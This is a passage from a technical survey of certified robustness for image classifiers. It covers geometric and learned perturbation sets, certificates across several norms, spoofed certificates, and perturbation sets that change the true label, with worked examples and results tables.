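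The other way is to split the range of the parameter and certify each piece separately. With ten pieces in the example, the intervals for the two pixels are each 0.1 wide, and the sum stays between 0.9 and 1.1. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* because intervals take little enough computation to use in training. They describe their work as the first deterministic certified defence against geometric changes.

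Their verifier computes intervals in three steps:

1. For each pixel of the new image, find the range of positions in the old image that it may come from.
2. Compute intervals for the weights that the neighbouring pixels receive.
3. Multiply these weights by the pixel values and add up.

The first two steps depend on the transformation and the image size but not on the pixel values, so the program does them once per batch. According to Yang and colleagues, this makes the verifier between 60 and 42,600 times as fast as the previous best. They could certify complete test sets of 10,000 images, whereas the DeepG paper had used 100.

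Certifying an image requires a positive margin on every piece, but computing the loss on all pieces at each training step would again be too slow. Yang and colleagues draw a random parameter value θ and use only the interval from θ − ν to θ + ν:

κ · loss(image transformed by θ) + (1 − κ) · loss(interval bounds for θ ± ν).

The vector ν takes the place of ε and gives each kind of change its own width. Over many steps the random intervals cover the whole range, so the loss approximates an average over the pieces rather than the loss on the worst piece. This average can be low even if the certificate fails at one angle.

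Yang and colleagues extended the method to networks that output a number, such as a steering angle. The loss for these networks penalises how far both the lower and upper bounds are from the correct value. They used the method to verify a self-driving network under geometric changes.

Newer work on deterministic geometric certificates has focused on verifying already trained networks. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) improve DeepG's linear relaxation and Lipschitz step and run them on GPUs. They report better precision and speed than earlier verifiers.

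### Sets learned from data

Nobody has a formula for how lighting or weather can alter a photograph. Wong and colleagues ended their 2018 paper by saying that one of the field's major challenges was choosing which perturbations a network should resist. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020), Wong and Kolter addressed this by fitting the perturbation set to pairs of original and altered images.

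Their model is a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that learns to produce altered versions of an image x from a short list of numbers z, called the latent vector. The perturbation set contains everything that the generator G can produce from a latent vector of limited length:

S(x) = { G(z, x) : ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε }.

The generator can be attached to the front of the classifier, so that the attacker chooses the latent vector z and the perturbation set is an ℓ2 ball again. The bounds from the earlier sections then apply in principle, but the generator's extra layers make them looser. Wong and Kolter avoided this by certifying with randomised smoothing over the latent vector.

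A linear generator avoids this problem. If G(z, x) = x + Bz for a matrix B, the support function is g·x + ε‖Bᵀg‖₂. The simplest case is a single latent number that shifts the brightness of all pixels equally. In the two-unit network with ε = 0.5, this shift never affects the second unit, because its input is the difference between the pixels and equal changes cancel. The exact worst margin is 0.75, and the linear bound with the fixed slope gives 0.531, compared with 0.156 for the ℓ∞ ball, which also allows unequal changes.

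A certificate for a learned set covers only what the generator can produce. If the training pairs contain no fog, the set probably contains none either, so the certificate does not guarantee robustness to fog.

### Automating the construction

Deriving a separate bound for each combination of network and perturbation set would be tedious and error-prone. Wong and colleagues' dual layers had already automated the part that depends on the network. In 2020, Xu and colleagues published auto_LiRPA (linear relaxation based perturbation analysis), a library that applies the same idea to general computation graphs and keeps the perturbation set in its own module.

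The library records the network as a graph of elementary operations and passes linear bounds backwards through it, as CROWN does. At the end it has a vector g and a number c such that

margin ≥ g·z + c for every input z in the set.

The calculation depends on the perturbation set only in its last step, where the program minimises g·z over the set. This minimum is the set's support function with its signs reversed. For an ℓ2 ball of radius ε around x, it is g·x − ε‖g‖₂. To add a new kind of perturbation, a user writes the function for this step, which then works with all the supported network types. Since every operation in the calculation is differentiable almost everywhere, the bound can be used directly in a training loss.

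Xu and colleagues also reduced the computation for datasets with many classes. Their "loss fusion" treats the cross-entropy as one more operation in the graph and bounds its value directly, so the program computes one bound instead of a margin bound for each incorrect class. According to Mao and colleagues, this reduces the computation by a factor equal to the number of classes, which is 200 on TinyImageNet, where the original CROWN-IBP was too slow to run.

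### Changes to the training data

In all these cases, the attacker changes the input of a trained network. MIBP-Cert (2025) considers an attacker who changes the training data. The perturbation set then consists of altered training sets, each of which may produce different weights. The method bounds, step by step, all the weights that training could produce, and certifies a test input if every network within these bounds gives the same answer. The certificate assumes that the test input is unchanged, so it offers no protection against adversarial examples.

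The support function is no longer enough for this problem because it requires known weights. Suppose a network has a single weight w and is trained on the squared error ½(wx − y)². One gradient step subtracts a multiple of (wx − y)x from w, and both w and x are now uncertain, so the update contains products of unknowns. MIBP-Cert handles these with mixed-integer bilinear programs, which keep the products and the on-off states of the ReLUs. Solving these programs takes far more computation than passing intervals through a network, and the method has to solve them for successive training steps.

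## What happens outside the chosen perturbation set

At the input (0.5, 0.25), the linear bound certifies the network with two hidden units against every change of up to 0.5 in each coordinate. Lowering x₂ alone by 0.8 makes the hidden units output 0 and 1.05, so the margin becomes 0 − 1.05 + 1 = −0.05 and the prediction changes. The certificate is still true, because the new input lies outside the perturbation set. Its practical value depends on whether the changes people worry about stay inside the set.

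### What an ℓ∞ certificate implies for other norms

A certificate for one perturbation set also covers every smaller set inside it. For example, an ℓ∞ certificate of radius ε covers the ℓ2 ball of radius ε, because a change with ℓ2 length at most ε changes no pixel by more than ε. For the same reason, it covers the ℓ1 ball of radius ε, where the absolute changes add up to at most ε. It does not fully cover any larger ℓ2 or ℓ1 ball, because such a ball contains an image in which a single pixel has changed by more than ε, and the certificate does not apply to that image.

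The ℓ∞ ball itself reaches much further in other directions. In an image with d values, its corners are at ℓ2 distance ε√d.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Largest ℓ2 ball covered | ℓ2 distance to the corners | ℓ2 radius that Wong and colleagues trained for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 1.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 0.008 | 0.43 | 0.141 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 0.141 |

An ℓ∞ certificate would need a radius of 1.58 to cover the ℓ2 ball of radius 1.58 on MNIST, and an ℓ∞ ball that large contains every possible image. On CIFAR-10, covering the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.141 (36/255) would require an ℓ∞ radius 4.5 times as large as 8/255. Even at 8/255, the best ReLU networks certify only about 36% of images.

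An ℓ2 certificate also guarantees little against ℓ∞ perturbations. An ℓ2 certificate of radius r covers the ℓ∞ ball of radius r/√d, which is 0.056 for the MNIST radius above. For the CIFAR-10 radius it is 0.65/255, less than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

### Two balls and the space between them

Certificates for two norms together cover more perturbations than a certificate for either one alone. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) derives what a network's robustness to all changes in an ℓ1 ball and an ℓ∞ ball implies for every norm in between.

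On MNIST, the largest ℓ2 ball inside the union of an ℓ1 ball of radius 1 and an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 has radius 0.105, barely more than the 0.1 that the ℓ∞ ball covers alone. An attacker can leave both balls by changing one pixel by just over 0.1 and spreading a total change of 0.9 evenly over the other 783 pixels, which adds very little to the ℓ2 length.

The convex hull of an ℓ1 ball of radius 1 and an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 contains an ℓ2 ball of radius √(1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.316, much larger than any in their union. With the CIFAR-10 radii that Croce and Hein chose, 2 for ℓ1 and 2/255 for ℓ∞, the largest ℓ2 ball has radius 0.037 in the union and 0.125 in the hull. A linear classifier that is robust on both balls is also robust on the hull, because a flat decision boundary can't cut into the hull without cutting into one of the balls.

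A ReLU network is linear only within a region where no hidden unit switches on or off. Croce and Hein therefore measure the distance from the input to the nearest point where a unit switches or the region's linear formula changes its prediction. If this distance is ρ₁ in ℓ1 and ρ∞ in ℓ∞, the network's prediction stays the same under every ℓ2 change up to about √(ρ₁ρ∞). In the two-unit example, the second unit switches where x₁ = x₂, at ℓ1 distance 0.25 and ℓ∞ distance 0.125. This guarantees an ℓ2 radius of 0.177, although the decision boundary is 0.75 away.

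Wong and Kolter's bound covers the convex hull of its perturbation set, even where the network is nonlinear. A verifier that uses the larger of ε∞‖g‖₁ and ε₁‖g‖∞ at every step, where ε∞ and ε₁ are the radii of the ℓ∞ and ℓ₁ balls, therefore certifies the whole hull, which two separately computed certificates do not.

### Certified networks under other attacks

Norm inclusion guarantees only a minimum level of robustness outside the chosen perturbation set, and a trained network may resist much more. Croce and Hein tested this on ℓ∞-certified networks trained with Wong and Kolter's method. They reported the error under attack and the certified error on the first 1,000 test images. The datasets include GTS, a set of German traffic sign photographs.

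| Dataset | Radii (ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1) | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1, 0.3, 1 | 4.4% / 4.4% | 2.8% / 100% | 3.6% / 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1, 0.3, 1 | 32.4% / 32.4% | 30.5% / 99.2% | 42.7% / 100% |
| GTS | 4/255, 0.2, 3 | 36.1% / 36.6% | 41.1% / 77.7% | 87.8% / 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255, 0.1, 2 | 46.6% / 48.0% | 39.9% / 66.1% | 51.9% / 100% |

Certificates transfer badly to other norms. None of these networks has a certificate for a single image in ℓ1, which gives them a certified error of 100%. A network with that certified error can still be robust. On MNIST, attacks in ℓ2 and ℓ1 did less damage than attacks in ℓ∞, so the network may well be robust in ℓ2 and ℓ1 even though no one can prove it. The comparison also favours ℓ∞ because, for that norm, Croce and Hein added an exact verifier that was too slow for the others.

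On the traffic signs, by contrast, an ℓ1 attack raised the certified network's error to 87.8%, compared with 60.5% for an ordinarily trained one. Certified training had made the network more vulnerable to this attack, and its higher clean error (15.6% against 6.8%) explains only part of the difference. On CIFAR-10, the certified network had the lower error under attack, at 51.9% compared with 61.0% for the ordinary one.

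One possible cause is that training on the linear bound can leave large weights on hidden units that stay off throughout the chosen perturbation set. An ℓ1 attacker can turn on such units by concentrating the whole change on a few pixels.

### Why robustness to one norm can exclude another

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh prove that in some tasks no classifier can resist two kinds of change at once. In their example, the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label most of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of d weak features equals the label times a tiny constant η, plus random noise of standard deviation 1.

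Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.02. A classifier that adds up the weak features is right 97.7% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker who shifts every feature by 0.04 reverses them all and reduces its accuracy to 2.3%. An ℓ1 attacker who can change the features by a total of 2 barely affects this classifier, because the sum typically has a magnitude of around 200. The ℓ∞ attack is harmless to a classifier that uses only the strong feature, but the ℓ1 attacker can flip that feature from 1 to −1.

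Combining the features does not help. An input whose strong feature indicates +1 and whose weak features indicate −1 could be a positive example after the ℓ∞ attack or a negative example after the ℓ1 attack. The classifier has to give the same answer in both cases, so its accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100%, and their average is no better than guessing.

The radii in this proof are just large enough for each attack to erase one kind of feature. Tramèr and Boneh concede that the proof's distributions are much simpler than real data. They also looked for the same conflict in MNIST networks that were trained on attacks and had no certificates. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images.

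| Training | Clean | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 10 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.0% | 8.5% | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 99.1% | 91.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% | 6.8% |
| ℓ2 attacks | 98.5% | 0.4% | 71.8% | 68.0% | 0.4% |
| ℓ1 attacks | 98.9% | 0.0% | 50.6% | 78.5% | 0.0% |
| Worst of the three attacks | 97.2% | 71.7% | 56.0% | 62.6% | 52.4% |

If a single network could match the specialists, and its failures in the three norms fell on the same images, its accuracy in the last column would be 71.8%. Training on the worst of the three attacks reached only 52.4%. Part of the shortfall comes from the attacks used in training. The ℓ∞-trained network had learned to ignore pixel values below about 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, so the hidden units that apply this threshold start out inactive and give no gradient. PGD in ℓ2 left the network's accuracy at 78.1%, while an attack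 that doesn't use gradients reduced it to 14.0%. Training on the worst of the three attacks produced the same thresholds, and so gave a false impression of robustness to ℓ2 and ℓ1. An upper bound on the loss doesn't depend on an attack succeeding, and Tramèr and Boneh name certified training for several norms as one possible remedy, though they expected the bounds to be weak.

The conflict was milder on CIFAR-10. With an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 and an ℓ1 radius of 2000/255, the jointly trained network had 61.1% accuracy against both attacks, where the best possible was 66.2%.

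An attacker may also mix two kinds of change in one image, using part of the allowance for each. For two norm balls, the set of all such mixtures is again the convex hull of the union. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 61.1% to 58.0%, which suggests that the network is close to linear near the images. For networks trained on both ℓ∞ noise and small rotations and shifts, mixing the two lowered accuracy more, from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Separate certificates for the two sets would not cover such mixtures.

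### Training certificates for several norms

Croce and Hein turned their geometric result into a training penalty called MMR-Universal. For an image x, it considers the nearest places where a hidden unit switches or the prediction would change, and adds

λ₁ · max(0, 1 − d₁/γ₁) + λ∞ · max(0, 1 − d∞/γ∞)

for each, where d₁ and d∞ are its ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances from x, γ₁ and γ∞ are the distances to aim for, and λ₁ and λ∞ are weights. The penalty is not an upper bound on the robust loss. It suits relaxation-based verifiers all the same, because it makes more units stable.

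With this penalty, the certified error for all three balls together was 20.8% on MNIST, 52.9% on Fashion-MNIST, 52.4% on the traffic signs and 64.6% on CIFAR-10. The networks certified for ℓ∞ alone had a certified error of 100% on every dataset. On the traffic signs, the certified error with the penalty was lower than the error under attack of every other network in the study except one trained on attacks in all three norms. The wider guarantee reduces accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clean error rose from 38.9% for the ℓ∞-certified network to 47.0%, and certified error in ℓ∞ rose from 48.0% to 63.8%.

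Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, built a similar guarantee on SABR, the mixed loss that puts a small interval box around an attack point. Their framework, CURE, finds one attack point in the ℓ∞ ball and one in the ℓ2 ball, then computes an interval loss around each. They call it the first deterministic framework for certified robustness in several norms, although Croce and Hein had published deterministic certificates for the same three norms five years earlier.

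The simplest versions of CURE minimise a weighted sum of the two losses, train on the larger one, or use one loss for each half of the batch. CURE-Scratch trains on the larger loss and adds bound alignment and gradient projection. Bound alignment penalises differences between the margin bounds in the two norms for images that the network already certifies for one norm. Gradient projection also runs an epoch of ordinary training from the same weights and, in each layer, keeps the part of that update that is aligned with the certified update. CURE-Finetune starts from a network already certified for ℓ∞ and trains it briefly with bound alignment. The table gives certified accuracies on CIFAR-10.

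| Training | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| ℓ2 only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| Weighted sum | 51.3% | 23.9% | 34.0% | 38.6% | 21.4% |
| Larger loss | 51.5% | 33.9% | 19.5% | 21.6% | 16.8% |
| Half the batch each | 53.0% | 28.9% | 28.0% | 34.6% | 24.0% |
| CURE-Scratch | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |
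| CURE-Finetune | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

Training on ℓ∞ alone leaves almost no images certified for the other norms. CURE-Scratch raises the share of images certified for all three norms from 3.5% to 26.3% and loses only about two points each of ℓ∞ certified accuracy and clean accuracy. CURE-Finetune certifies more images but loses nearly 12 points of clean accuracy. Almost every image it certifies for ℓ∞ is also certified for the other two norms, so the certificates seem to concentrate on the same easy images.

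On MNIST, with radii of 0.3, 1 and 2, accuracy certified for all three norms rose from 38.5% to 70.5%. It rose from 12.9% to 23.5% on TinyImageNet, where the best method simply used one loss for each half of the batch.

Jiang and colleagues also certified these networks against changes not used in training. Averaged over three sets of small geometric and brightness changes to CIFAR-10 images, certified accuracy was 28.1% for the ℓ∞-trained network and 34.9% for the network trained on the weighted sum. The ℓ2-trained network did best on the set containing only rotations of up to ten degrees, with 36.6%, but it certified no images for the other two sets.

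Certified accuracy against 2 × 2 pixel patches on CIFAR-10 was 0% for both single-norm networks, 0.2% for the weighted sum and 16% for the best CURE network. These certificates come from a separate verification for patches. They don't follow from the norm certificates, because a patch that turns one pixel from black to white already lies outside all three norm balls. The gains show that robustness can extend to neighbouring sets, but it has to be measured for each set.

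### Corruptions that nobody chose

Weather, bad cameras and bad handwriting also alter images, but not adversarially. In CTBench, the benchmark of ℓ∞ training methods, Mao and colleagues tested their networks on MNIST-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption that leave the digit recognisable. None of the networks had been trained on these corruptions. For each corruption, the researchers divided accuracy on the corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones.

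They report that certified training improved this ratio compared with ordinary training except under changes in brightness, where adversarial training failed too. But they also write in the same discussion that certified training either greatly improves or significantly worsens the ratio, depending on the corruption, so the benefit is less general than the first statement suggests. Certified training did particularly well on images reduced to their edges, while adversarial training did better on images with a stripe across them.

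The networks with the highest certified accuracy were not consistently the best on corrupted images, and training at a radius of 0.3 instead of 0.1 usually made little difference.

The failure under brightness changes may have the same cause as the failures in other norms. A network trained to suppress pixel values below a threshold can misclassify an image when brightening raises the whole background above that threshold. Someone who expects brightness changes can compute the linear bound for a uniform shift instead of relying on an ℓ∞ certificate.

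### Wrong labels with valid certificates

An attacker can also use the certificate to mislead. The Shadow Attack, from *Breaking certified defenses* (2020), makes changes to an image that are large in norm but hard for a person to notice. The network then mislabels the image, and the verifier issues a large-radius certificate for the wrong label. The paper calls this a spoofed certificate.

In the two-unit network, lowering x₂ by 2 moves the input to (0.5, −1.75), where the margin is −1.25 and the network predicts the rival class. Throughout the ball of radius ε = 0.5 around this point, the first unit is off, the second is on, and the margin is at most −0.25. The verifier correctly certifies that the network predicts the rival class everywhere in the ball. If a person would still assign the input to its original class, the certified prediction is wrong.

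*Breaking certified defenses* acknowledges that the attack does not invalidate the certificates, whose theorem covers only changes no larger than ε. Unlike the false certificates caused by rounding, these are calculated correctly. The mistake is to treat a certificate as evidence that the label is correct. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) makes the more general point that certification alone cannot tell clean inputs from adversarial ones, because adversarial examples can have certificates too.

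The theorem does limit how small such a change can be. Suppose the original image has a certificate of radius r for the right label, and the altered image has one of radius R for a wrong label. No input can lie in both balls, since the network would have to give it two labels. The images must therefore differ by more than r + R in at least one pixel. For two certificates at 0.1 on MNIST, this difference must be more than a fifth of the brightness range. For two certificates at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, it need only be just over 4/255, which few people would notice. The limit therefore does little to rule out spoofing at the radii now achievable on colour photographs.

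The attack does not affect the certified errors in earlier sections, because researchers compute them on unaltered test images with known labels. It matters for an operator who accepts every certified input, because flagging uncertified inputs is guaranteed to catch attacks only if they stay within ε.

### Changes inside the set that alter the true label

A perturbation set can also be too large. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues looked for small changes to an image that make a person see a different digit but leave the network's classification the same. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but networks that are insensitive to the change still classify the image as a 3.

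Researchers altered 100 MNIST test images, by program and by hand, and asked several people to label the results. They counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit.

| ℓ∞ radius | Altered by program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A network with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4 agreed with people on only 60% of the images altered by program within that radius and 12% of those altered by hand. The certificates made this disagreement nearly unavoidable. If people change their label on 88% of the images and the network provably keeps its label on 87%, both must happen on at least 75%, assuming the 100 images are typical.

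The same arithmetic applies at 0.3, the standard large radius for MNIST. A classifier that agreed with people on every image in the ball could be certified on at most 74% of the test images, because for the other 26% some change within the radius alters the digit. The networks in CTBench are certified on about 94%. For roughly a fifth of the test images, they are therefore certified to give an answer that people would call wrong somewhere in the ball. The 26% was estimated from 100 images and could be off by several points, but not by enough to explain the difference. Higher certified accuracy at this radius is therefore no longer a clear improvement.

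At a perturbation radius of 0.5, every pixel can move to the middle of its range. A 3 and a 5 can then become the same uniform grey image, so no network can classify both correctly under every allowed perturbation.

Let ε\* be the size of the smallest change that alters an image's true label. A certificate with a radius above ε\* covers some changes that alter the label. A smaller radius reduces this problem but leaves the network sensitive to harmless changes, because a certificate with a radius below ε\* leaves out larger changes that preserve the label, such as a slight shift of a digit. Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained for radii below 0.1 were more vulnerable to label-altering changes than undefended networks.

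A distance measure would avoid this choice if it always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task. With such a measure and one labelled example of each class, one could classify any new image perfectly by choosing the nearest example. So nobody should expect to define the ideal perturbation set, the changes people would not notice, before solving the task.

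The evidence for this problem so far comes from MNIST, the only dataset where networks are robust to changes of large norm. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple and a hermit crab with a strawberry in two large photographs, which took ℓ2 changes of 19 and 22. Certified radii on colour photographs are still far smaller than this, but Tramèr and colleagues expect the problem to appear there too if the radii grow.

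### Sets that come from a specification

The theorem never covered inputs outside the perturbation set, which answers the objection about spoofed certificates but not the one about changes inside the set. Combining several sets, or learning one from data, can bring the set closer to the changes people have in mind. However, a learned set covers only the changes its generator can produce, and each added norm has so far reduced accuracy.

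Both objections are strongest when a norm ball stands in for human perception. In other applications, the set can be part of the specification. Suppose a network reads several sensors, and the manufacturer guarantees that reading i is never off by more than eᵢ. The possible true values then form a box with a separate radius for each input, and the linear bound adds Σ eᵢ|gᵢ| instead of ε‖g‖₁. No one has to judge whether a change is visible, but the certificate depends on the manufacturer's figures, and a broken sensor can still be off by more than eᵢ.

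The correct answer can also change within a sensor's tolerance. If two situations that call for different actions can produce the same reading, no classifier can be right in both, and a missing certificate means the sensor is not precise enough.
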